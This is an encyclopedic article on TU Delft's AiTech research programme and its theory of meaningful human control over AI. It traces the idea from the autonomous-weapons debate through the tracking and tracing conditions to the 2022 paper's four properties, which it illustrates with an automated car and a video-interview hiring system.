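# TU Delft's AiTech programme and its four properties of meaningful human control

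## From the debate on autonomous weapons to a Delft research programme, 2014–2022

AiTech is a research programme at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. Its researchers study meaningful human control, under which people can steer an AI system and are rightly answerable for what it does, even when it acts without direct commands. TU Delft launched the programme in 2018, according to Mondai's *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), and staffed it with computer scientists, mechanical engineers, industrial designers and philosophers. In 2022 they published a joint paper naming four properties that an AI system needs for people to stay in control of it. The phrase "meaningful human control" predates AiTech and comes from the debate on autonomous weapons.

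### The responsibility gap and the weapons debate

A responsibility gap opens when an AI system causes harm for which nobody can properly be held responsible. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain how such a gap could arise in an army. The programmers of a weapon know its limits well, but they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions about its use. The commanders accept that role, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training. If it then kills civilians, neither group both understood the weapon and felt responsible for it. Blaming a commander anyway would not close the gap. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a charge that ignored these would be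 unfair and hard to sustain in court.

Autonomous weapons made the problem urgent because, once launched, they select and attack targets without further human intervention. Opponents argued that robots could not reliably tell combatants from civilians or judge how much force was proportionate. Some added that a machine should never decide whether a person lives or dies, however good the technology becomes. Opponents also worried that nobody would be held responsible for war crimes or fatal accidents. The demand for meaningful human control combined these objections.

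Article 36 (2016), a British disarmament group, says it coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". According to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*, the group urged the government in an early paper not to develop weapons that could attack without such control. States first discussed a ban on autonomous weapons in May 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and Article 36 circulated a memorandum on the phrase beforehand. The politics blog Duck of Minerva observed that the memorandum did not define it. The memorandum's purpose was to start a discussion about how much control is appropriate.

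The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in a paper for the think tank CNAS, recorded it as a major theme of the 2014 talks. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gave reasons for its appeal: "control" is more precise than talk of a human "in the loop", "meaningful" stresses the quality of the control, and the phrase implies that people answer for each attack. Article 36 later listed key elements, including timely human judgement, a chance to intervene in time and accountability, but conceded that the list did not settle how much control would be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven saw this as a practical problem as much as a theoretical one, because without a detailed theory of what the phrase means, policymakers do not know which rules to derive from it and engineers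 do not know which design guidelines to derive.

### Tracking and tracing

The two philosophers, both at TU Delft, looked for that theory in the literature on free will. They started from compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. For a compatibilist, responsibility depends on whether the process behind an action responds to reasons in the right way, and that process might include machines. A compatibilist therefore need not conclude that handing any decision to a machine destroys responsibility, as someone might who ties responsibility to a special power that only humans possess.

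From the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza they took the idea of guidance control, which a person must have over an action in order to be responsible for it. It has two requirements, and both concern the "mechanism", meaning the process that leads to the decision:

- The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, it must let the person recognise strong reasons for or against acting and act on them. An agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but whose phobia stops him, fails this requirement.
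- The mechanism must be the person's own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects, and she must have proper evidence for both beliefs. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin meet this requirement, because they chose the method knowingly and cannot blame the coin. A victim of brainwashing does not meet it.

Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control concerned the mechanism within a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widened that mechanism to include the machines through which people act, so that operators, software and interfaces form one decision-making process. This is close to what AiTech's researchers later called a human-AI system. Each requirement of guidance control becomes a condition on that larger system.

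The tracking condition is that the system's behaviour must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Applied to a method M that a soldier uses to find out whether children are present at a target, the idea yields two conditionals:

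- if children were not present, M would not indicate that they were;
- if children were present, M would indicate that they were.

A good record is not enough to satisfy the conditionals, because they also cover situations that never occur. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system under meaningful human control has to track both the morally relevant facts around it and the reasons of the people it serves. If either changed, its behaviour would have to change accordingly.

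AiTech's joint paper *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), which circulated in draft before its publication in 2022, explains the tracking condition by comparison with a thermometer. The mercury column rises and falls with the temperature of the room, but does not move when only the humidity changes. Similarly, a system that meets the tracking condition varies with the reasons of the relevant people and ignores whatever merely happens to accompany those reasons.

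The tracing condition is that the system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral and technical understanding of it. The 2018 example is a drunk driver, who may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink. With an autonomous system, responsibility may have to be traced through many people and several machines. At least one of the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The army in the earlier example fails this condition because its programmers have one half of this understanding and its commanders the other.

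Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also use the thermometer to explain tracing. Nobody could have the required understanding if the thermometer moved the mercury at random, and a person who did not know that mercury expands with heat would not have it either. A designer has to guard against both faults in the instrument and gaps in the user's knowledge.

The theory does not require a human to pull the trigger. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro had insisted that a human take a "near-time decision" before each attack, while another author, Roorda, thought that NATO's targeting procedures could keep autonomous weapons under control without one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to weigh the weapon's accuracy,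 its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the risk of enemy tampering, the training of its operators and other factors, and being officially responsible for doing so does not make a person capable of it.

Changes to a system's surroundings or to institutions can also help bring it under meaningful human control. For example, a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under such control if road builders give it a separate lane. Institutional changes include new training and licensing for drivers.

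Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions and is plainly to blame. The theory identifies who is responsible for an act but does not determine whether the act was right. It also leaves open whose reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is sufficient, which proved more troublesome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the answers depend on the context and the norms that apply there.

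### Early criticisms

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set out to address three complaints about the concept of meaningful human control: that it was ill-defined, ignored operational context, and gave designers no concrete guidance.

The first came from Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for the magazine *Technology and Society*, she called meaningful human control "ill-defined" and "possibly a red herring". The term might mean that a human launches the weapon, possibly from thousands of miles away, or that a human watches it until impact, under time pressure that invites mistakes. She recalled that American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. Humans were in control throughout, and one investigation counted 130 human errors among the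 causes. Cummings proposed "meaningful human certification" instead. Officials would certify in advance which targets are legitimate and under what conditions, and any weapon would have to be proven to identify and engage them better than a human would.

Her examples count against real-time supervision, which the Delft theory does not require. Deciding in advance what a weapon may attack, with a clear line of accountability, would fit the tracing condition quite well. The charge of vagueness is harder to answer.

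Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, pressed the second complaint. In a 2018 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Autonomous weapons: operationalizing meaningful human control*, she had already noted that rival labels such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" differ little once their backers spell them out. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) argued that the concept had won wide support while nobody knew what it meant in practice, and that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the conditions under which armed forces work. She concluded from military practice that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Her criticism bears on the Delft theory because "relevant" reasons and "sufficient" responsiveness have no content until someone specifies the context.

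The third complaint came from supporters of the theory at Delft itself. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) called the 2018 account "very promising" but thought it needed further development before designers could use it. Their example was cars that a human and a computer take turns driving. Traffic psychologists commonly divide driving into planning the trip, manoeuvring and operating the controls. On that scheme, a person might count as being in control simply because the car follows her general plan, even if she has no idea how it does so. Tracking requires more, but a designer who wants to build it in must first know whose reasons matter, and which ones. If "relevance" stays vague, that choice may be arbitrary. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed arranging reasons on a scale by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. They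 also preferred to treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees.

Veluwenkamp (2022) later raised an objection about the kind of reason a system must track. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, he argued that these must be normative reasons, the considerations that really count for or against an act, and that a system tracking the wrong kind is morally problematic. He also argued that for tracking to help settle who is responsible, the theory must assume that reasons differ from one agent to another. This assumption conflicts with many forms of consequentialism, which hold that the same reasons apply to everyone.

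### How AiTech began

By the time most of these criticisms appeared, TU Delft was already trying to turn the theory into engineering. *Human control of artificial intelligence*, an article in the university's news magazine, Delta, describes how this started. The association of Dutch universities had set up a research programme on the digital society, and Karel Luyben, then rector of TU Delft, asked professors Inald Lagendijk, a computer scientist, and Jeroen van den Hoven, co-author of the 2018 theory, whether and how the university could play a part.

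Lagendijk and van den Hoven walked round the campus to see what their colleagues were doing and found AI in decision-support software, robots, drones and almost self-driving cars. The researchers they met were enthusiastic, but when the two asked more searching questions, most were not entirely sure how the software worked or what an error in its input would do. Lagendijk thought that institutions kept issuing codes of behaviour, while few people were working out how to comply with them through research, design and engineering.

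AiTech was meant to do that work. It had €2 million, half from the university's Executive Board and half from the faculties involved. Eight postdoctoral researchers would spend two years on meaningful human control. They would come from four faculties: computer science and electrical engineering, mechanical engineering, industrial design, and technology and policy, where the philosophers worked. Each would divide their time between two faculties and a shared AiTech centre. The designer Elisa Giaccardi and the roboticist Martijn Wisse joined the two founders, with Luuk Mur as secretary.

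Applicants' research proposals had to meet three requirements. The project had to raise awareness of human control over applied AI. The researcher had to draw up criteria for what human control involves in the case at hand, and be able to quantify it. The work had to lead to a technical application. Within those limits the postdocs could choose their own approach. The organisers based this arrangement on the economist Mariana Mazzucato's idea of mission-driven research.

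Delta gave modest examples of suitable problems. In one, a self-driving car brakes hard for a bump in the road and the car behind runs into it, which raises the question of whether the road builder, the manufacturer, the software developer or the second driver is responsible. In another, a charging station cannot serve every electric car at once, and the problem is who goes first and how the operator convinces the others that this is fair.

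Lagendijk told Delta he would be delighted if, after two years, the team had "four or five examples" in which it had defined meaningful human control more clearly and built it into technical systems.

In November 2018 TU Delft brought the subject to a lunch debate at the European Parliament in Brussels. Knowledge4Innovation's agenda, *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists Tim van der Hagen, rector since that January, as moderator. David Abbink, a professor of human-robot interaction who later joined AiTech's core team, spoke about robots as extensions of the body, as partners in shared control and as teammates. He ended with the problem of how a whole society stays in control of large numbers of robots. Aimee van Wynsberghe, an ethicist at TU Delft, called for long-term funding so that ethicists could work alongside designers.

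### Engineers, designers and philosophers together

AiTech had five projects under way when it presented itself to other researchers at a symposium on 26 September 2019. The programme of TU Delft's *1st AiTech Symposium* shows roughly what each discipline contributed. Van den Hoven and Santoni de Sio opened with the ethics of AI from the standpoint of meaningful human control. From computer science, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert spoke on uncertainty and Evgeni Aizenberg on designing for human rights. The mechanical engineers spoke on human-machine interaction: Abbink on engineering systems under meaningful human control, Niek Beckers on quantifying a user's trust, and Arkady Zgonnikov on how predictable human-AI interactions are. Two outside speakers, Gerhard Fischer and Erwin Boer, gave keynotes on human-centred design and on autonomous vehicles in safety-critical situations.

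Giaccardi and her fellow designer Maria Luce Lupetti both spoke at the symposium and helped to organise it. Delft Design for Values' *Videos 1st AiTech Symposium on Meaningful Human Control Now Online* summarises their talks. Giaccardi discussed how hard it is to keep control of autonomous systems when daily life is unpredictable. Lupetti discussed the stories people tell about such systems, and suggested that designers could make objects to explore where different stories lead. TU Delft's *1st AiTech Symposium – an impression* (2019) describes two interactive sessions in which speakers and audience examined AI failures and discussed what meaningful human control would have meant in each.

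The organisers closed with an invitation to the AiTech Agora, a series of meetings open to interested researchers and students, weekly at first. Three talks show its range:

- In 2020 Paul Pangaro, of Carnegie Mellon University, spoke on cybernetics, the study of how systems with a purpose set and reach their goals. Pangaro (2020), in *Cybernetics, AI, and Ethical Conversations*, separates options, which are anything possible, from choices, which are the options that suit this user at this moment. An interface designer, on his view, should offer choices. The public lecture also contained a call from Pangaro to revive the Macy Meetings, the conversations across disciplines from which cybernetics grew.
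- On 18 November 2020 Mario Sosa Hidalgo presented unfinished research on how data scientists reflect on their own practice, and on how those reflections compare with what critics of data science say. The record is VU Amsterdam's *Presentation at AITech Agora (TU Delft)* (2020).
- On 25 May 2022 Alessandro Bozzon, a professor of human-centred AI who had recently joined the core team, discussed how his own work related to the joint paper, then still under its draft title. In the announcement, TU Delft's *AiTech Agora* (2022), he described himself as a novice in meaningful human control after more than a decade of research on AI and its users.

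The Agora gave the team regular contact with people outside the original group, but it is unclear whether this changed their work. The joint paper's acknowledgements list only Santoni de Sio, for comments on an earlier version.

A clearer example of combining engineering and ethics is "Designing for Human Rights in AI", which Aizenberg and van den Hoven published in the journal *Big Data & Society* in August 2020. The paper takes its values from philosophy and its procedure from design research. According to TU Delft's summary, it begins with the danger that people will trust an unjust decision because it is automated and numerical. Such decisions affect dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. The paper offers a roadmap for turning fundamental rights into design requirements. Developers involve the people whom a system will affect early on, and work out with them what a right requires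 in that setting. The process is meant to be structured, inclusive and transparent. It draws on value-sensitive design, a method for building moral values into technology from the start, and on participatory design, in which future users help to shape a product.

In a master's project from the same summer, industrial design student Jeroen ter Haar Romenij designed a job-search platform to help graduates find a first job. Many struggle to do so, partly because they cannot describe their skills convincingly and partly because employers describe their vacancies badly. On the platform, people explore vacancies by the tasks involved, and applicants and employers state their preferences in the same terms, which should improve the matches. AiTech reported the project in its news in June 2020, but the news item does not link it to Aizenberg and van den Hoven's method or give results from real job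 seekers.

Other members worked on the concept itself. TU Delft's *Project 6* lists a study by Stefan Buijsman and Veluwenkamp of the information users need to notice when an algorithm is wrong and step in. It also lists plans for a handbook with chapters from philosophy, law and engineering, whose editors did not intend to settle on one notion of control. The largest effort on the list was the joint paper, which thirteen authors from all four faculties published in the journal *AI and Ethics* in the summer of 2022.

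## The 2022 paper: where a system may act, and what people and AI must know of each other

AiTech's joint paper first appeared in late 2021 as a preprint titled *Meaningful Human Control over AI Systems: Beyond talking the talk*. In it, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) presented four properties as necessary for any AI system under meaningful human control. The journal *AI and Ethics* received a version on 7 January 2022, accepted it on 15 April and published it online on 18 May under a new title, "Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development". The paper then appeared in the journal's 2023 volume. In the published version, the authors removed "necessary" from the abstract and the main heading but kept a qualified form of the claim in the text.

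The team found the properties by abductive thinking, which reasons back from a desired result to something that could produce it. In the version they took from design researcher Kees Dorst, the designer knows what value to achieve and which working principle to use, and has to find something that achieves the value through that principle. The value was meaningful human control, and the principle was tracking and tracing, the two conditions from the 2018 theory. The team brainstormed solutions, grouped them by theme and condensed the themes into four properties. These are more concrete than a demand that a system respond to moral reasons, but much less so than a specification for a particular car.

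Brainstorming of this kind can produce good candidates, but it cannot show that the list is complete or that another team would have arrived at the same four. The preprint does not report which ideas were discarded, though it does explain how the first three properties fit together. Designers who draw a moral boundary in advance will miss some situations, so people must be able to correct the system later. To do that, they have to perceive what is going on, which the second property covers, and be able to act on it, which the third covers.

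### The car and the video interview

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues applied the properties to two imagined systems. Both can seriously harm people, but they differ in how fast a person must react, whether the AI has a physical body, and whom it affects.

The first is a conditionally automated car. It keeps its lane, adjusts its speed, responds to objects and events on the road, and deals with pedestrians and other vehicles. In normal conditions it can complete a whole trip without help, which the manufacturer stresses in its advertising. The driver may take her hands off the wheel, but she must still supervise the car constantly and take over whenever it alerts her with a visual message and a loud sound. The car does not monitor whether she is paying attention. Its software for recognising objects and predicting behaviour was trained on data from extensive tests on public roads.

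The second system screens job applicants, who record video answers to questions the employer wrote in advance. Software scores their suitability by linking facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity, willingness to learn and conscientiousness. It learned these links from video interviews with current employees and from their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who go through to the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer get an explanation. The employer likes the system because it saves the cost of extra screening staff. He also wants a more diverse workforce and believes software is less prone to discriminate. That belief is doubtful, because the software learned from current staff what the company already rewards.

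### Property 1: what a system can do and what it ought to do

The first property requires an explicit moral operational design domain (moral ODD) and an AI that stays within it. The term extends the car industry's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system can work as its designers intended. Outside those conditions, a human driver is responsible. An ODD usually covers material elements, such as road type, obstacles and weather, and relational elements, such as the expected interactions between the car and pedestrians.

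Engineers have mostly treated the ODD as a technical boundary and tried to expand it. A moral ODD also specifies the situations in which the system ought to operate, and those in which it could but should not. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hammer, which a person can use to injure somebody but ought to use on nails. Because this is common sense, the user is responsible for an attack, and the manufacturer only for a defect, such as a head that comes loose and hurts someone. People often have no such shared understanding of a complex AI system, so its designers have to write the boundary down.

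They first model the setting by listing the things, people and relationships that the system will encounter and working out how each affects its behaviour. Software developers call such a structured description an ontology and already use ontologies in programs that adapt to their surroundings.

The designers then add the moral reasons of the people concerned, which they gather from literature, past cases, interviews and workshops. For the car, these might include preventing accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence. In hiring, the employer may want less discrimination and more applicants, while the applicants may want a say in how they present themselves. Because these reasons can conflict, the authors ask designers to include every group concerned and communicate the result carefully.

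Finally, the designers have to keep the system inside the boundary. For the material elements, they can use geofencing, which confines a vehicle to a mapped area, or route planning that keeps drones away from places where a crash would endanger many people. For the relational elements, the authors point to flight envelope protection, which stops a pilot from giving commands that would take the aircraft outside its operating limits, and they think designers could adapt it even to AI without a physical body.

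Moral limits are the hardest to enforce. No sensor detects when an applicant loses her say in how she presents herself, for example. A developer may be able to guarantee that the rate of some unfair outcome will very probably stay below a set level, but the paper warns that such probabilistic guarantees might not hold in real use. The tools available for the first property work worst on the limits that the moral ODD adds to an ordinary one.

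The authors accept that the moral boundary will stay blurred, because much of what matters morally is hard to measure and people disagree about it. They conclude that humans, not the AI, must decide whether and when the system should depart from the boundary. Judging whether the system has stayed inside it requires deliberation about the AI, the people around it and their legal and social setting, which may lead to a decision not to use AI there at all. The boundary also shifts over time. In the preprint, they point out that the people affected and their reasons change, and that a system in use may behave in ways nobody anticipated.

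### Whose reasons count

On the day of publication, TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* (2022) described the moral boundary as what the system ought to do "according to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant stakeholders". That wording leaves open whether a stakeholder's reasons are those that actually move her or those that ought to.

One of the thirteen authors, Veluwenkamp (2022), insisted on the second reading in a solo paper that November. His example is Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. That belief and desire are her motivating reason, but if it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella. A system that tracked her motivating reasons would copy her mistake, which might matter if the system were a weapon or a car.

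Veluwenkamp's main argument comes from the theory of responsibility on which meaningful human control rests. A drug addict who cannot resist her craving acts on motivating reasons, such as her desire for a high and her belief that the drug will provide one. She still lacks control, because she cannot act on her good reasons to stop. Veluwenkamp concluded that responding to motivating reasons is not enough for control, and therefore objected to colleagues who had explained tracking in terms of intentions, plans or goals.

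The objection affects how designers draw up a moral ODD, though not its definition. "Ought" is already a normative word, so the definition is consistent with Veluwenkamp's view. But interviews and workshops record what people believe their reasons are, and those beliefs may be mistaken or prejudiced. An employer may sincerely say he wants people who "fit in". Somebody then has to judge whether that is a good reason, and the paper's methods for gathering reasons do not settle it.

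A system that tracked only good reasons could also be overbearing. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse, whereas it plainly should refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. Kozlovski, who is also at TU Delft, separates the two cases with a moral ODD that limits what the car may judge as well as what it may do. It could forbid driving on lawns except in an emergency, and prevent the car from evaluating the passenger's reasons for choosing a destination.

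Kozlovski then argues that a system can stay within the boundary and still make choices that nobody's reasons determine. Sometimes the reasons for two options make neither one better, but do not make them equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Choosing between job candidates can be similar. Both may fall well inside the moral ODD, and ranking one a few points above the other is then more precise than the reasons justify. The boundary is not useless because of this problem, and Kozlovski leaves the remedy to later research.

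Veluwenkamp's other objection concerned responsibility. If the operator of a self-driving car and its designer share the same moral reasons, we cannot determine which of them is responsible from the fact that the car tracks those reasons. Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the theory can deny that reasons are shared in this way, which means rejecting many moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but then they lose the support of the theory of responsibility. The third option, which he finds most plausible, is to use tracing instead of tracking to decide who is responsible.

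In September 2026, Baum, Kiener and colleagues accepted his point about normative reasons in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, but proposed another answer to the problem of shared reasons. They consider a person who delegates work to an AI agent, such as a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence. Many of her reasons come from her roles. She has to make time for particular students because she supervises them, and keep manuscripts confidential because her institution requires it. Even if everyone has some reason to value mentoring or confidentiality, these duties are hers, so an agent that tracks them is tracking her reasons in particular.

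Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this works only where such a person holds such a role. An employer who delegates screening to software fits the description. The rejected applicant and the pedestrian in front of the car have delegated nothing, yet a moral ODD is also supposed to take account of their reasons. For them, Veluwenkamp's suggestion to leave responsibility to tracing looks safer.

### Property 2: compatible pictures of the situation

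An agreed boundary is of little use if the driver and the car have different pictures of the situation. The second property therefore requires shared representations, meaning compatible pictures of the task, the setting, each side's role and the desired result. Each side also needs a picture of the other's abilities and limits. The AI has to allow for people's physical limits and limited attention, and people have to know the AI's weaknesses so that they do not rely on it too much. Both need to represent the moral reasons in the moral ODD and update their pictures when those reasons change.

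The danger is clearest when the driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control, so nobody is steering. The imagined car's design and marketing make this mistake more likely, because its advertising stresses what it can do alone and it cannot detect that the driver has stopped watching.

Designers must first decide which representations each side needs, and in how much detail. A car approaching a pedestrian might need only her position and path, or it might also need her age, height and intentions. In hiring, the main question is what "competence" means. Teamwork and creativity mean different things in different jobs, and people dispute what counts as either. The imagined software bases its definition of competence on the performance reviews of existing staff. An applicant may have a different idea of what the job demands, and she cannot find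 out which definition the software used. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider it critical that applicants, employers and the AI use the same job-specific definition.

To turn such needs into requirements, the authors recommend co-active design, a method that one of them, Catholijn Jonker, helped develop. It treats people and machines as depending on each other in a joint activity. Its guidelines help designers make each side observable and predictable to the other, and decide what the two must communicate and when. This communication can take place through training, messages or behaviour. For example, a car might move slightly to test whether another driver has understood what it is about to do before it goes ahead.

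The AI's assumptions about people also need checking. Software that plans around human drivers may plan excellently but still be wrong about how they behave. The 2022 paper recommends that developers test such assumptions and build in models of human behaviour that have both a theoretical basis and empirical support.

They are more cautious about inferring what people want from how they behave. Inverse reinforcement learning uses someone's behaviour to estimate the "reward function" that the person seems to be maximising. It usually assumes that people plan rationally, but people depart from this in systematic ways. A driver who follows the car ahead too closely may be in a hurry or may have misjudged the gap, and the behaviour alone does not show which. The authors think the technique can still help to keep representations aligned. Veluwenkamp's objection also applies here, since even a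 perfect estimate of what moves a driver would not show whether she has good reason to act on it.

### Knowing when the algorithm is wrong

Users should have some idea of when not to believe an AI system. In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) say this is difficult because of epistemic dependence, meaning that users struggle to check the system's output independently. In their example, which is close to the hiring scenario, recruiters who use HireVue's software receive a score for each interview. They could watch the recording instead, but they rarely have time, so in practice they depend on the score.

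Explaining the algorithm does not necessarily help. If a program decides by tossing a coin, a user can understand it completely and still have no way of telling whether today's answer is right. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose that designers supply defeaters, pieces of information that reduce the user's justification for believing the output. Suppose that E is a low score and H is the claim that the applicant is unsuitable. New information D is a rebutting defeater if it counts against H directly, so that

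p(H | E and D) < p(H | E), and p(H | D) < p(H).

An exceptionally good reference would do this. An undercutting defeater weakens the support that E gives to H. Following the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, they measure that support as

log [ p(E | H and K) / p(E | not-H and K) ],

where K is what the user already knows. D undercuts the score if adding it to K makes this quantity smaller. A warning that the software is less reliable for the applicant's minority group could do so, because a low score would then do less to separate unsuitable applicants from suitable ones.

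To decide which defeaters to provide, designers can go through the ways in which a system fails, as engineers do for mechanical parts. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp list five:

- The system is not fully accurate. If a video classifier reports a cat, a separate program that detects barking can contradict it.
- The cases differ from the training data, perhaps because the world has changed. The interface can flag an unusual case.
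- The system lacks relevant information. A program that counts only school degrees will miss a job seeker's new coding skills, so she needs a way to report them.
- The system is biased. A recruiter has reason to doubt a rejection if the software would have accepted the same applicant had she been a man.
- The system relies on a correlation with no causal basis.

The information also has to reach the user in time. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, after mistaking it for a military aircraft. The ship carried a log of commercial flights, and its systems showed the plane climbing, not descending as an attacker would. But the operator missed the flight in the log amid confusion over time zones, and the altitude was on screens far from the one that tracked the flight path. Similarly, HireVue's recordings are of little use to a recruiter who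 has no time to watch them.

Correlations with no causal basis are the hardest of the five to guard against. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp know of no ready tool for detecting them and advise designers to consult the scientific literature before building the system. Their examples include programs that infer emotions from facial expressions. The imagined hiring software goes further and infers creativity and conscientiousness partly from faces. If research does not support that inference, the employer would do better to leave facial expressions out of the assessment than to put a warning beside each score.

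## The 2022 paper: who can intervene, who answers, and what the four properties prove

A driver who realises that her car has made a mistake must also be able to correct it. The third property therefore requires people and AI to have enough ability and authority over the system for people to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that without these, the human becomes a scapegoat, blamed when the system leaves its moral operational design domain (moral ODD) despite having had no way to bring it back. People need reasonable ways to overrule the AI, such as correcting its behaviour, setting it a new goal or reassigning part of the task.

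### Property 3: ability, authority and responsibility

The authors took their rule for dividing control from Flemisch and colleagues, who had studied how drivers and automated vehicles cooperate:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability is what an agent can do. It includes the skill to perceive and analyse a situation, decide and act, as well as the necessary tools and time. A driver without a steering wheel lacks a tool, and an employer who sees the applicants' scores only after the selection has ended lacks time. Authority is what an agent may control. The driver may brake, steer and take over at any moment, while the employer sets the pass mark and decides whom to hire. Responsibility is what a person answers for. The authors reserve it for humans, so an engineer, designer, operator, user or manager has to answer for whatever the AI is able and allowed to do.

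The signs compare ranges of tasks, not measured quantities. Agents should have authority only over tasks they can perform, and people should be responsible only for tasks they have authority over.

In their practical advice, however, the authors write that authority should not be smaller than ability, which reverses the first part of the rule. The sentence appears in both the preprint and the journal version, but it is almost certainly a slip, because they state the rule correctly a few paragraphs earlier and base the whole property on it. Flemisch and colleagues' observation that people who rate their abilities highly tend to want matching authority is a different point. Designers who took the reversed sentence literally would give a very capable AI authority over everything it can do.

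To illustrate the correct rule, suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres a second, warns its driver two seconds before it reaches an obstacle, which is then 56 metres away. She needs four seconds to look up, understand the situation and steer clear. She has the authority to take over during those two seconds, since nothing prevents her from turning the wheel, but she lacks the ability. Under the rule, she should not be responsible for failing to avoid the obstacle in that time. The designers could make the car warn her at least 111 metres ahead. If its sensors cannot detect obstacles that far away, the designers could limit the car to 50 km/h, at which speed 56 metres takes about four seconds.

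Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, consider it unreasonable to expect a driver to watch the road constantly when the car does most of the driving, though the manufacturer might argue that she should have. People still tend to hold the driver primarily responsible, so they blame her for failing to do more than she was able to do.

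The hiring system can create the same mismatch without time pressure. A manager who merely approves the software's list has final authority over who gets the job, but has not examined the assessment closely enough to exercise that authority. Closer attention would only partly help, because the software in the 2022 scenario does not explain its scores.

### Restoring the balance

Designers can correct a mismatch by increasing ability or reducing authority. Either way, they first need a realistic picture of what the people and the AI can do. They can draw on psychological and physiological research to assess people, and the 2022 paper recommends studying the AI's behaviour in context as well as its benchmark scores. Training can give people new skills, though these may decay if the automation does nearly all the work.

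If the driver's ability drops during a journey, the car can draw her attention back to the road or enter a fallback state. Engineers in HAVEit, a European research project on automated vehicles, built both into their designs. The automation gave up control only after clear signs that the driver had taken it, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal. If she did not take over in time, the car stopped safely.

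In one case, HAVEit's engineers also knowingly broke the rule that authority should match ability. The driver kept the authority to override the car in emergencies too sudden for a human to react to, because the law at the time required that drivers could always override.

Shared control avoids a sudden handover because the person and the AI work on the same task continuously, for instance by both applying force to the steering wheel. The 2022 paper suggests this could be particularly useful when a situation quickly moves beyond what the moral ODD anticipated and a human has to adapt. But assistance also changes how people behave. Drivers with intelligent steering assistance may speed, for example, which makes it harder to keep the car within its moral limits.

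An AI can lose ability even if nobody touches its software, because the world may no longer match its training data. Methods for detecting this "concept drift" look for changes in the relation between the inputs and the outcome the system is meant to predict. In hiring, a job might change so much that old performance reviews no longer indicate who would do it well. The rule implies that the software should then have less authority until its developers retrain and test it.

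### Property 4: linking outcomes to human decisions

If the driver or the manager could have intervened but did not, somebody has to establish who answers for the result. The fourth property requires explicit links between the AI's actions and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The authors distinguish two:

- **Forward link:** people who make a morally significant decision about the system's design, deployment or use should be aware of their responsibility for it at the time, even if the AI carries it out.
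- **Backward link:** for any consequence of the system's actions, others should be able to identify readily the human decisions and actions that led to it.

The backward link depends on records, so the authors want people to log and report all relevant decisions about design, use and policy. A log for the hiring system might show who chose the performance reviews as training data, who set the pass mark and who approved the final list.

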